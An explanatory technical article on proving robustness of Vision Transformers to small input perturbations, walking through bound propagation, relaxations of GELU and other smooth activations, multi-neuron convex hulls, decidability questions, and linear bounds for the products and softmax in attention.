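# Verifying Vision Transformers against input perturbations: robustness proofs beyond ReLU networks

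## What must be proved, and what a Vision Transformer computes

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves in a specified way on every input in a specified set. For image classifiers, the property to prove is usually robustness, which means that no small change to a given image changes the class the network assigns to it. Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for the eye to notice but which the network misclassifies. Testing cannot rule these out because it covers only the images tried.

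Most verification methods were developed for networks whose only nonlinear part is the ReLU, the function max(0, x), whose graph is made of two straight lines. The Vision Transformer, an image classifier that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, instead multiplies pairs of computed quantities, divides, takes exponentials and applies a smooth activation function called GELU. A robustness proof must account for all of these operations.

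### The property, and what counts as a proof

Nobody can write down a formula for which pictures show a dog. With such a formula, we would probably not need the network (Bollig, 2026, lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*). Robustness is easier to formalise because it only compares the network's output on one image with its output on similar images.

Take an image x₀ that the network f classifies correctly as class y. The network outputs one number per class (a logit), and the class with the largest logit is its answer. Now fix a perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to any single input value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1/255 is one grey level of an 8-bit image. The set of all images that differ from x₀ by at most ε in every pixel value is the ℓ∞ ball around x₀. The property, in the form that Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) use in *Neural Network Verification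 with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, is then

h(x) = min over i ≠ y of ( f_y(x) − f_i(x) ) > 0, for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The difference f_y(x) − f_i(x) is the margin of the true class over class i. With ten classes, all nine margins must stay positive over the whole ball. A verification instance consists of one network, one image, one radius and a time limit.

The images cannot be checked one at a time. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 input values, and at a radius of 1/255 each can typically take three whole grey levels. The number of possible images therefore has nearly 72,000 digits, even without counting values between the grey levels.

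An alternative that takes less computation is to look for a counterexample. A PGD (projected gradient descent) attack starts at a point in the ball, follows the gradient towards a smaller margin, and moves back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. If the attack finds a misclassified image, the property is false. Repeated attacks that find none still don't prove the property, because they may have missed a counterexample.

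An attack still gives an upper bound on the share of images that can be proved robust, because no verifier can correctly prove robustness for an image on which an attack succeeded. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports this bound alongside the share its verifier proved robust, using 1,000 test images per network. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the verifier proved robustness for 72.7% of the images, and the upper bound was 73.2%. On a fully connected network with eight layers of 100 neurons, the figures were 62.0% and 82.0%, which left 20% of the images with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

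A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves the property in every instance. Soundness is essential, but completeness takes a lot of computation, and many useful verifiers do without it. They compute a lower bound on the minimum of h over the ball. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may be on either side of zero.

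### Bound propagation on two neurons

The standard way to get such a lower bound is bound propagation. It bounds each nonlinear function above and below by linear functions (a linear relaxation), then substitutes these backward through the network until the bound depends only on the input pixels. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) gave the method a general form, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

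Let the image have two pixels, both at 0.5, and let ε be 0.5, so that each pixel may take any value from 0 to 1. A radius of that size is absurd in practice, but it keeps the arithmetic short. The network has two hidden neurons and one margin:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1  
z₂ = x₁ − x₂  
h = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 1.25

At the unperturbed image both z₁ and z₂ are 0, and h is 1.25.

The relaxations first need intermediate bounds, which are limits on the values z₁ and z₂ can take. Both are 0 at the centre of the ball, and each pixel can change each by at most 0.5, so both lie between −1 and 1.

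The next step relaxes the ReLU by bounding it between two lines. When the range from l to u contains zero, the ReLU lies below the chord that joins its two end points, u(z − l)/(u − l), which is 0.5z + 0.5 in the example. It lies above the line αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues choose α = 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and α = 0 otherwise, to minimize the area between this line and the ReLU. In the example, α = 1.

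Substitution follows, and here signs matter. A lower bound on h needs the lower line for any ReLU that enters with a plus sign and the upper line for any ReLU that enters with a minus sign. So z₁ replaces ReLU(z₁), and 0.5z₂ + 0.5 replaces ReLU(z₂):

h ≥ z₁ − 0.5z₂ + 0.75 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.25.

The right-hand side has the form A·x + c, with A = (0.5, 1.5) and c = −0.25. Its minimum over the ball has a closed form, since the worst image simply moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its coefficient:

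A·x₀ − ε‖A‖₁ + c = 1 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 = −0.25,

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The bound is negative, so CROWN cannot decide this instance. The property is in fact true. The real minimum of h is 0.25, which it reaches at x = (1, 0), and the missing 0.5 is the price of having replaced bent functions with straight ones.

For a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer. It gets the intermediate bounds by treating each hidden neuron in turn as the output and running the same procedure on it, so loose bounds in an early layer widen the relaxations in every later one. For m layers of n neurons, the amount of computation grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues could still handle a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The procedure works for any activation function that can be bounded by two lines, not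 only ReLU.

The slope α leaves room for improvement. Any value between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a verifier can treat the slopes as free parameters and tune them by gradient steps, stopping whenever it likes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built their verifier *Fast and Complete* on this idea, which now goes by the name α-CROWN. In the toy network the bound as a function of the slope is

0.75 − 0.5 ( |α − 0.5| + |α + 0.5| ).

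Gradient ascent starts at α = 1 and lowers the slope to 0.5, where the bound equals the exact minimum, 0.25. This bound is enough to prove the instance. In a deep network, optimising the slopes in early layers also tightens the intermediate bounds in later layers. Xu and colleagues showed that the final bound can therefore be tighter than that of a linear programming solver, which optimises the final bound with the intermediate bounds fixed.

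### Splitting ReLUs

Tuning the slopes seldom works this well on real networks. When the bound is still negative, verifiers use branch and bound. They split the range of some neuron into parts, compute a bound for each part, and split again wherever the bound is still negative. The property holds if every part ends with a positive bound.

The only sensible place to split a ReLU is at zero. The function is exactly 0 below that point and exactly z above it, so a split neuron needs no relaxation. Suppose the slope in the toy network had stayed at 1 and the verifier split z₁. In the half where z₁ < 0, ReLU(z₁) is 0 and the bound becomes 0.75 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. Its minimum over the ball is 0.25, so that half is verified.

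In the half where z₁ ≥ 0, ReLU(z₁) equals z₁. CROWN had already used this line, so the bound is still −0.25. The bound takes this value at the image x = (0, 0), which lies outside this half because z₁ is −1 there. Plain bound propagation takes its worst case over the whole ball and cannot use the constraint z₁ ≥ 0 to exclude that image.

Wang and colleagues fixed this in β-CROWN with a Lagrange multiplier. They subtract βz₁, with β ≥ 0, from the lower bound. Where z₁ ≥ 0, the subtraction cannot increase the expression, so it remains a valid lower bound for that half. With β = 1, the bound becomes 0.75 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ again, whose minimum is 0.25, so the second half is verified too. As with the slopes, every permitted value of β gives a sound bound, and the method uses gradient steps to search for a good one.

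The multipliers matter for completeness as well as speed. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with plain bound propagation can remain undecided even after splitting every ReLU, because it cannot detect combinations of splits that no image can satisfy. They called a linear programming solver for the undecided cases. In β-CROWN, the bound for a contradictory combination grows without limit as the multipliers increase, which exposes the contradiction, and Wang and colleagues proved the procedure sound and complete. On a standard set of 100 instances for a small image classifier, the average time fell from 695 seconds in Xu and colleagues' verifier to 226 with the same rule for choosing which neurons to split, and the share left unsettled after an hour fell from 17% to 6%.

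ReLU is convenient because it guarantees that the search ends. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ linear pieces, and each piece is an easy problem. But deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete even for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case, and 300 neurons allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex, an early complete solver, could take several hours on a network of that size with only five inputs. Branch and bound works well when good bounds settle large groups of pieces at once.

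### From pixels to class scores

A Vision Transformer first cuts the image into square patches. An image of H × W pixels and patches of P × P give N = HW/P² patches. In ViT-Base, the smallest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, a 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each (16 × 16 pixels in three colours). A fixed matrix maps each patch to a vector of length D, which is also 768 in this model. The network then prepends one extra vector, the class token, and adds to each of the 197 vectors a learned constant that encodes its position. These steps are all affine in the pixels, so a verifier can represent them exactly.

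The 197 vectors, or tokens, then pass through a stack of identical layers, twelve in ViT-Base. Each layer has an attention block and a small feedforward network (MLP):

z′ = MSA(LN(z)) + z  
z_next = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

LN is layer normalisation, MSA is multi-head self-attention, and the z and z′ terms come from residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. This addition is linear, even when both terms vary.

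Layer normalisation processes each token v separately. It computes the mean μ of the token's entries and their variance σ², the average of (v_i − μ)², and replaces each entry v_i with (v_i − μ)/√(σ² + δ), where the small constant δ prevents division by zero. It then applies a fixed rescaling and shift. The mean is linear in v, but the squaring, the square root and the division are nonlinear, and the division's numerator and denominator both change with the image.

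In the attention block, fixed matrices turn every normalised token into three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention score of token i for token j is the scaled dot product

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √D_h,

where D_h is the length of these vectors, 64 in ViT-Base. Softmax turns the scores of each token into positive weights that add up to one,

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im),

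and the output for token i is the weighted sum of values Σ_j a_ij v_j. ViT-Base does this twelve times in parallel in every layer, in so-called heads, and a further fixed matrix combines the results.

Attention is where Vision Transformers differ most from the networks CROWN was designed for. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by weights fixed in training, which is a linear operation. In attention, the weights a_ij depend on the image. A perturbation changes both the query and the key, and then both the attention weight and the value, so each product has two varying factors. The division in softmax also has two varying inputs, which are dependent because exp(s_ij) is the numerator and also a term in the denominator.

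After attention, the MLP processes each token separately. It applies a linear map to a longer vector (3,072 entries in ViT-Base), then the activation function GELU, then a linear map back to the original length. GELU is defined as x·Φ(x), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The original Transformer for text used ReLU here, and *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) notes that the designers of the Vision Transformer gave no reason for the change. The change makes verification harder, since ReLU would have kept at least this step piecewise linear.

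At the end, the network discards all tokens except the class token, which can represent the whole image because, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, self-attention has let it draw on every patch. One more layer normalisation follows, and then a fine-tuned model computes the logits with a single linear map. The pre-training version has an additional tanh hidden layer. The proof can omit a final softmax over the classes because it doesn't change the order of the logits.

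| Step | Nonlinear operation | Two varying inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Patches, embedding, positions | none | – |
| Layer normalisation | square | no |
| | square root | no |
| | division | yes |
| Queries, keys and values | none | – |
| Attention scores | product of query and key entries | yes |
| Softmax | exponential | no |
| | division | yes |
| Weighted sum of values | product of weight and value | yes |
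| MLP | GELU | no |
| Class output (fine-tuned model) | none | – |

In one pass over one image, ViT-Base evaluates GELU about 7.3 million times, computes about 5.6 million exponentials in attention, and forms some 715 million products of two quantities that both vary with the input. Half of these products are in the attention scores and half in the weighted sums. Every GELU, exponential, and product needs a sound relaxation. For a product, this is a pair of planes over the ranges of its two factors, whereas a ReLU needs only a pair of lines over the range of its single input.

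Splitting also loses the guarantee it has for ReLU networks, because no finite number of cuts makes a Vision Transformer exactly linear on each piece. Cutting GELU's input range leaves a curve on both sides, and a product of two varying factors becomes linear only when the range of one factor shrinks to a single point. Branching still helps, since smaller ranges give tighter relaxations.

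## Bounding activation functions other than ReLU

In a feedforward or convolutional network with smooth activations, bound propagation works as it does for ReLU once each activation is bounded by a line below and a line above. The hard parts are finding tight lines for a curve and deciding what to do when even the best lines are too loose.

### Chords and tangents

The classic smooth activations are S-shaped. Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises from 0 to 1, and tanh rises from −1 to 1. Both curve upward (convex) for negative inputs and downward (concave) for positive ones, with an inflection point at zero.

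Suppose the input range from l to u lies entirely on the negative side. The chord that joins the two end points then lies above the function, and every tangent lies below it. For tanh, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses the chord with slope (tanh(u) − tanh(l))/(u − l) and the tangent at the midpoint m, with slope 1 − tanh²(m). On the range from −2 to 0 this gives, after rounding,

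0.420x − 0.342 ≤ tanh(x) ≤ 0.482x.

On the positive side the chord and the tangent swap roles.

Verifiers tend to use the tangent at the midpoint because it minimises the area between the two lines. The area under a line over an interval is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint, so the best lower line is the one that is highest there. A lower line can't be higher than the function at that point, and the midpoint tangent reaches the function's height. With a chord above and this tangent below, the enclosed area is the width times the difference between the average of the function's two end values and its value at the midpoint.

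When the range contains zero, the chord may cut through the curve and bound it on neither side. The upper line then starts at the left end point and touches the curve at some point d on the positive side, where

σ′(d)(d − l) = σ(d) − σ(l).

This equation has no closed-form solution, but bisection solves it quickly. The lower line mirrors the upper one, starting at the right end point and touching the curve on the negative side. If the range lies mostly on one side of zero, one of the touching points falls outside the range, and the chord is a valid bound in place of that line. CROWN already had hand-derived rules of this kind for sigmoid and tanh in 2018.

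A small area doesn't guarantee a good final bound. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two sigmoid neurons, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Its output margin is 7σ(z₂) − σ(z₁). Both z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2, so the rule above gives the lines 0.204z + 0.472 and 0.204z + 0.527, which enclose an area of 0.22. The resulting lower bound on the margin is −0.079, so the proof fails.

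They then replace these lines with the tangents at the two end points, 0.104z + 0.329 and 0.104z + 0.670. The area between the lines is now six times as large, but the bound rises to 0.177 and the proof succeeds. The true minimum is 0.334, at x = (−1, 1), where z₂ is −2. The new, flatter lower line touches the sigmoid at that point, while the earlier, steeper one is 0.055 too low there, an error that the network multiplies by seven.

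The best choice of lines therefore depends on the weights in later layers, as the best slope α does for ReLU. On 20 networks, Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared the average radius certified by VeriNet, a verifier that minimises area, and DeepCert, which prefers parallel lines. VeriNet did better on 13 networks and DeepCert on 7, always by less than 3%. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also propose their own choice of lines, but their proof that it is optimal for networks with several hidden layers requires all weights to be non-negative.

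### GELU, before and after a split

GELU takes a little more work. Its derivative is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the normal density. Since φ′(x) = −xφ(x), the second derivative is

φ(x)(2 − x²).

The second derivative of GELU is positive between −√2 and √2 (about ±1.41) and negative outside, so GELU is convex in the middle and concave on both sides. It has two inflection points, compared with one for sigmoid.

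On a range inside the middle section, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower line. On a range entirely outside it, on either side, the tangent is the upper line and the chord is the lower line. A range that contains one inflection point needs the construction for S-shaped functions. On the range from 0 to 3, for example, the midpoint tangent is unsound as a lower line because it rises above GELU before x reaches 3. A valid lower line is 1.077x − 0.236, which touches the curve at 0.976 and meets it again at the right end point. The chord still works as the upper line on this range because GELU(x)/x = Φ(x) increases with x.

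Even when the input range contains both of GELU's inflection points, a verifier can use the line 0.5x as a lower bound. This line never lies above GELU, since Φ(x) is above one half for positive x and below one half for negative x. It is the tangent at zero, and a tangent at another point may suit an asymmetric range better.

In *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions*, Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022) derived GELU's envelopes, which are the highest convex function below it and the lowest concave function above it, for global optimisation in process engineering. The envelopes also limit how tightly a robustness verifier can bound GELU with lines when it considers each neuron alone, since no valid linear bound can pass between them.

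The range from −1 to 1 allows a direct comparison with ReLU. GELU is about −0.159 at the left end and 0.841 at the right, so the chord has slope 0.5. The tangent at zero has the same slope:

0.5x ≤ GELU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.341.

The area between these lines is 0.68. For ReLU on the same range, the area is 1 whatever the slope α of the lower line.

This difference also appears in the two-neuron network used earlier to illustrate CROWN. With GELU in place of ReLU, the first pass gives h ≥ x₂ + 0.409. The minimum of this bound over the ball is 0.409, which is the exact minimum of h, and the first pass is enough to prove the instance. For the ReLU version, plain CROWN gave −0.25. The comparison somewhat favors GELU, because its midpoint tangent happens to have slope 0.5, the value that gradient ascent had to find for ReLU.

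Splitting the range at zero makes ReLU linear on each half, so the area between its bounds falls to 0. GELU is still curved on each half. On the right half, its chord is 0.841x and its tangent at 0.5 is 0.868x − 0.088, and the area between them is about 0.075. The left half adds the same area, for a total of about 0.15.

More cuts reduce the area but increase the number of subproblems. Four equal pieces leave an area of 0.037 and eight leave 0.009, so doubling the number of pieces divides the area by about four but never brings it to zero. The number of subproblems multiplies across neurons. Splitting ten ReLUs once each gives 1,024 combinations, and those ten neurons are exact in each one. Cutting ten GELUs into four pieces each gives more than a million combinations, and the GELUs are still curved in every one.

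A smooth activation can start with a tighter relaxation than ReLU, but no finite number of splits makes the relaxation exact. Splitting can still tighten the bounds enough to verify an instance, and Shi and colleagues found that it helps on networks with sigmoid, sine and GELU activations.

### Why exact solvers do not carry over

Exact verifiers for ReLU networks depend on there being only two cases per neuron. Mixed-integer programming gives each neuron whose range contains zero an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and describes y = ReLU(z) by

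y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These constraints force y to be 0 when a is 0 and to equal z when a is 1. SMT solvers, which combine logical case distinctions with arithmetic, work through the same two cases.

Another exact method represents the set of possible neuron values as polyhedra and splits them where the activation's linear pieces meet. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) extends this method from ReLU to leaky ReLU, hard tanh and arbitrary piecewise-linear functions. The method cannot handle GELU, because GELU is not made of finitely many linear pieces. A solver could replace the curve with many short segments, but it would have to allow for the error around each one, so the result would again be a relaxation.

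No one knows whether an exact verification algorithm exists for smooth networks. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that verification with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can answer every instance, if and only if the first-order theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable. Tarski asked whether that theory is decidable, and Bollig still describes the question as open in 2026. Antal and colleagues write that verification is "in most cases undecidable" for activations such as sigmoid and tanh, but no one has proved this.

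If anything, the evidence leans towards decidability. *Verisig* (2018), an early verifier for systems with neural network controllers, pointed out that reachability for sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, holds. By contrast, *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) shows that the related problem of training a network becomes undecidable once sine is allowed as an activation.

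For GELU, the formula matters. The exact version contains Φ, an integral that cannot be written as a finite combination of exponentials and arithmetic, so the 2023 equivalence doesn't directly apply. Many implementations instead compute

0.5x(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³))),

which, with its constants rounded to machine numbers, stays within the theory of the reals with exponentiation. The two formulas also give slightly different values, so a sound verifier must bound the one that the network actually uses.

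The complexity of verification depends on whether the question is exact. For activations including ELU, arctan and the Gaussian, exact verification is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) credits this result to earlier work by Wurm and contrasts it with a "robust" variant of verification, which is NP-complete under mild conditions that sigmoid, tanh and GELU all meet. In that variant, smooth networks are therefore in the same complexity class as ReLU networks.

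The gap between exact and approximate questions matters less in practice than in theory, because a verifier that keeps cutting the ball into smaller boxes can run forever only if the smallest margin over the ball is exactly zero. If the smallest margin is positive, the verifier will eventually prove the property, because its relaxations converge to the network's true output as the boxes shrink. If some image in the ball has a negative margin, a fine enough search will find such an image.

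δ-decision procedures avoid this case by accepting a small tolerance δ. They report either that no violation exists or that one exists once the property is loosened by δ. *Verisig* applied this idea by rewriting the network as a type of system that δ-decision tools could already handle. For images, the main obstacle is the number of boxes, which doubles with each input value whose range is split in two.

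### Letting a program find the lines

Deriving linear bounds by hand takes an expert's time, and the published bounds aren't necessarily tight. Paulsen and Wang (2022) mention in *LinSyn* that revising the sigmoid and tanh bounds nearly tripled their precision. Experts had also not yet derived bounds for many newer activations, including GELU.

The existing alternative was to break an unfamiliar function into familiar operations and bound each of them. The bound propagation library auto_LiRPA could do this, but the result was often poor. Paulsen and Wang's example is swish, x · sigmoid(x), on the range from −1.5 to 5.5. The library first encloses the sigmoid between 0.11x + 0.35 and 0.22x + 0.51, then bounds the product of x and the sigmoid, and arrives at

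−0.15x − 0.495 ≤ swish(x) ≤ 0.825x + 0.96.

At x = 5.5, the lower line gives −1.32, while swish is about 5.48. The line 0.5x, a valid lower bound for swish for the same reason as for GELU, gives 2.75. Composition gives such a loose bound because its second step treats x and sigmoid(x) as if they could vary independently. Wilhelm and colleagues call this the dependency problem and describe the same effect for several other activations.

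LinSyn treats the activation as a single function and needs only its definition. To find an upper line, it samples evenly spaced points in the input range and solves a small linear program. The solution gives the line that lies above the function at every sample and has the least area beneath it. This line may still dip below the function between samples, so a local optimiser estimates the largest violation, and LinSyn shifts the line up by that amount plus a small safety margin.

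LinSyn relies on dReal, a δ-decision solver, to guarantee soundness, which neither of these steps does. dReal splits the range into smaller intervals to prove that the line stays above the function. If the check fails, LinSyn moves the line up by another 10⁻⁶ and checks again. The whole procedure typically takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of lines. In effect, LinSyn runs branch and bound on one activation function so that bound propagation can use the resulting lines as proven bounds.

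Paulsen and Wang plugged LinSyn into auto_LiRPA and compared the result with the library's own composed bounds. They used two convolutional architectures, one with 2,608 neurons for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one with 5,376 neurons for small colour photographs (CIFAR), at radii of 8/255 and 1/255. They also tested LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on movie reviews, perturbing the numerical representation of the first word. For each network, they drew 100 test inputs and discarded those it misclassified.

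| Network | Activation | Certified, composed bounds | Certified, LinSyn | Time, composed (s) | Time, LinSyn (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Swish | 34% | 76% | 15 | 796 |
| | GELU | 1% | 72% | 359 | 814 |
| | Log-log | 0% | 24% | 38 | 867 |
| CIFAR | Swish | 3% | 35% | 69 | 1,077 |
| | GELU | 0% | 31% | 1,217 | 1,163 |
| | Log-log | 59% | 69% | 98 | 717 |
| LSTM | Sigmoid and tanh | 93% | 91% | 37 | 1,074 |

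In the two GELU rows, composition made the bounds so loose that almost nothing could be certified. The LSTM row supports the explanation. An LSTM multiplies sigmoid(x) by tanh(y), and because x and y are separate variables, composing the bounds loses no dependency between the factors. LinSyn gained nothing on the LSTM and took 29 times as long.

The baseline in these experiments had no hand-derived rule for GELU, so they don't show that synthesis beats a good one. On a range where GELU is convex, LinSyn's least-area criterion gives nearly the same chord and midpoint tangent that can be derived by hand from the second derivative, and the hand-derived formula needs no solver. Synthesis is more useful for functions with an awkward shape and for functions of several inputs, which LinSyn also accepts.

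### Bounding several neurons together

All of these methods bound each neuron separately, so they miss a second kind of dependency, between neurons that depend on the same pixels. In the two-neuron network, the inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ can each reach 1, but never at the same time, because |z₁| + |z₂| is at most 1 over the whole ball.

Suppose a verifier needs an upper bound on GELU(z₁) + GELU(z₂). The two chords add up to 0.5(z₁ + z₂) + 0.683, and since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ − 1 is at most 1, bound propagation gives 1.18. The true maximum is 0.84, reached when one of z₁ and z₂ is 1 and the other is 0. The chord is already the best possible upper line for each neuron, so choosing different lines would not tighten the bound. The missing constraint, GELU(z₁) + GELU(z₂) ≤ 0.84, involves both neurons.

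Multi-neuron methods find such constraints by considering a small group of neurons together. Given what is known about the group's joint inputs, they approximate the convex hull of its possible input and output values, which is the smallest convex set containing them. Computing the exact hull is slow or impossible, so the methods use a slightly larger set with flat faces, which a linear programming solver can handle.

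For smooth activations, the most general method of this kind is WraAct, which Ma, Wang and Bai (2025) presented in *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions*. It simplifies the curve with "double-linear-piece" functions, which have two straight pieces that meet at a bend, as ReLU does. This reduces the problem to enclosing the hull of bent lines, for which efficient techniques already existed. Ma and colleagues list GELU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling as supported activations on the *WraAct* project page.

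In the first part of the 2025 experiments, Ma and colleagues constructed hulls for functions such as sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling and compared WraAct with SBLM+PDDM, the best earlier method, which cuts the function into segments. WraAct was on average 400 times faster and produced half as many constraints. It was also 150 times as precise by the paper's own measure. It could handle groups with up to eight input dimensions within ten seconds.

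The second part tells us more about verification, because a tighter hull is only useful if it leads to more proofs. Ma and colleagues built WraAct into a verifier and ran it on 100 benchmark samples. It verified more than 40 of them, while single-neuron relaxations verified fewer than 10. It also verified up to 20 more than *PRIMA* (2021), an earlier multi-neuron verifier by Müller and colleagues. On residual networks with about 22,000 neurons, WraAct finished a sample within a minute. ViT-Base is much larger, with more than 300 times as many GELU evaluations per image as those networks have neurons, and it also has attention.

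Even exact convex hulls would leave some true properties unproved. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved that convex relaxations of ReLU networks are incomplete no matter how many neurons they combine. Their result for relaxations that treat each layer as a whole extends to every continuous non-polynomial activation, including GELU. These relaxations are incomplete because taking the convex hull of one layer's outputs adds combinations of values that no image produces, and the bounds on the next layer must then allow for them.

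Splitting the input set into convex parts removes this barrier. Mao and colleagues showed that, for ReLU networks, suitable parts make the bounds exact. They also found that multi-neuron relaxations need fewer parts than single-neuron ones. With GELU, splitting can bring the bound as close to the true minimum as a proof requires, but generally cannot make it exact.

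## The first transformer verifiers: bounding products and softmax

Attention multiplies and divides quantities that all vary together, whereas an activation function has only one input. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier to handle this, extending CROWN's linear bounds to attention. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presented DeepT, which replaces pairs of linear bounds with geometric sets called zonotopes.

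Both groups worked on text classifiers, where the tokens are words instead of image patches. A table maps each word to a vector, its embedding, and the layers that follow have the same structure as those in a Vision Transformer. According to *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024), both systems mainly address perturbations that move one or more embeddings within a small ball. Most points in such a ball don't correspond to any word, so a proof covers many inputs that nobody can type. Pixel perturbations are closer to real inputs, because every combination of grey levels is an image.

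### Planes for a product

An attention score is a sum of products xy, where x comes from the query and y from the key. Given intermediate bounds l_x ≤ x ≤ u_x and l_y ≤ y ≤ u_y, the pair (x, y) lies in a rectangle, over which xy forms a saddle-shaped surface. A linear relaxation of the product needs one plane below this surface and one above it.

Both x − l_x and y − l_y are at least zero, so their product is too. Multiplying out gives a lower plane:

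xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.

The differences u_x − x and u_y − y are also at least zero and give another:

xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y.

The upper planes come from multiplying a distance to a lower limit by a distance to an upper limit:

xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y  
xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y.

For x between 1 and 2 and y between −1 and 1, the four planes are

xy ≥ −x + y + 1 and xy ≥ x + 2y − 2,  
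xy ≤ x + y − 1 and xy ≤ −x + 2y + 2.

At the centre of the rectangle, x is 1.5 and y is 0, so the product is 0. Both lower planes give −0.5 there and both upper planes give 0.5. The gap of 1 is half the product of the two widths, 1 and 2, and the same formula gives the gap at the centre of any rectangle. If one factor is fixed, the gap is zero because the product is then linear. Doubling both widths quadruples the gap.

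Shi and colleagues proved that no other plane leaves less volume between itself and the surface. The difference between the surface and any plane is again a saddle, which has no lowest point inside a rectangle. A plane that lies below the surface at the four corners therefore lies below it everywhere, which reduces the problem to four inequalities. The two lower planes tie for the smallest volume, as do the two upper planes. The verifier always uses −x + y + 1 and x + y − 1, or their equivalents on other ranges. Computing them takes a few operations, whereas Ko and colleagues, who verified recurrent networks in 2019, had to search for their planes by gradient descent.

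Planes with equal volume can still give different final bounds. At the corner (1, −1), the plane −x + y + 1 is exact, while x + 2y − 2 is too low by 2. At (2, 1), x + 2y − 2 is exact and −x + y + 1 is too low by 2. The better choice depends on which corner the worst input is near. Liu, Zhang and Zhao point out in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) that neither plane is best in all cases. Any weighted average of the two is also a valid lower plane, so a verifier could tune the weight like the slope α of a ReLU. Huang, Wei and colleagues eventually developed bounds with adjustable parameters for the products in attention, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026).

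In ViT-Base, each score adds up 64 such products. If every factor has a range of width 1, the gaps at the centre add up to 32, and dividing by √64 leaves 4. Softmax then exponentiates the score, so an uncertainty of 4 becomes a factor of about 55 in the result. With ranges of width 0.1, the gap would be only 0.04, or a factor of 1.04.

### Softmax, one step at a time

Shi and colleagues break softmax into an exponential for each score, the sum of the exponentials, the reciprocal of the sum, and the product of this reciprocal with each exponential. The sum is linear and needs no relaxation. The exponential and, for positive inputs, the reciprocal are convex, so each lies below its chord and above its tangents. The planes for products bound the last step.

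The verifier has to use the reciprocal because a quotient is harder to bound directly. The difference between x/y and a plane can be smallest in the middle of the rectangle, so checking the corners is no longer enough.

The exponential's midpoint tangent can fall below zero at the left end of a wide range, and the lower bound on the sum might then reach zero, where the reciprocal is infinite. On the range from −2 to 2, for instance, the tangent is x + 1, which is −1 at the left end. Shi and colleagues therefore move the point of contact left, to at most 0.99 above the lower limit, so that the line stays positive. The line is still a sound lower bound, but at the left end it gives 0.0036 while the exponential is 0.135, which is 37 times larger. The same factor appears for every score whose range is wider than about 2, and it makes the upper bound on the reciprocal much too large.

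Even with narrow ranges, the procedure does not preserve the constraint that the attention weights add up to one. If two tokens have exponentials e₁ and e₂ that each lie between 1 and 3, the first token's weight, a₁ = e₁/(e₁ + e₂), lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

The sum d = e₁ + e₂ lies between 2 and 6. Its reciprocal r lies below the chord 2/3 − d/12 and above the midpoint tangent 1/2 − d/16, which puts r between 1/8 and 1/2. The planes for the product e₁r are

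e₁/8 + r − 1/8 ≤ a₁ ≤ e₁/2 + r − 1/2,

and substituting the lines for r gives

3/8 + (e₁ − e₂)/16 ≤ a₁ ≤ 1/6 + (5e₁ − e₂)/12.

The lower bound never falls below 0.25, the true minimum, but the upper bound reaches 1.33, although no attention weight can exceed 1. The two tokens' weights always add up to 1, but the relaxation allows any total from 0.75 to 2.33. If both tokens have the value 10, the attention output must be 10, but the verifier can only place it between 7.5 and 23.3.

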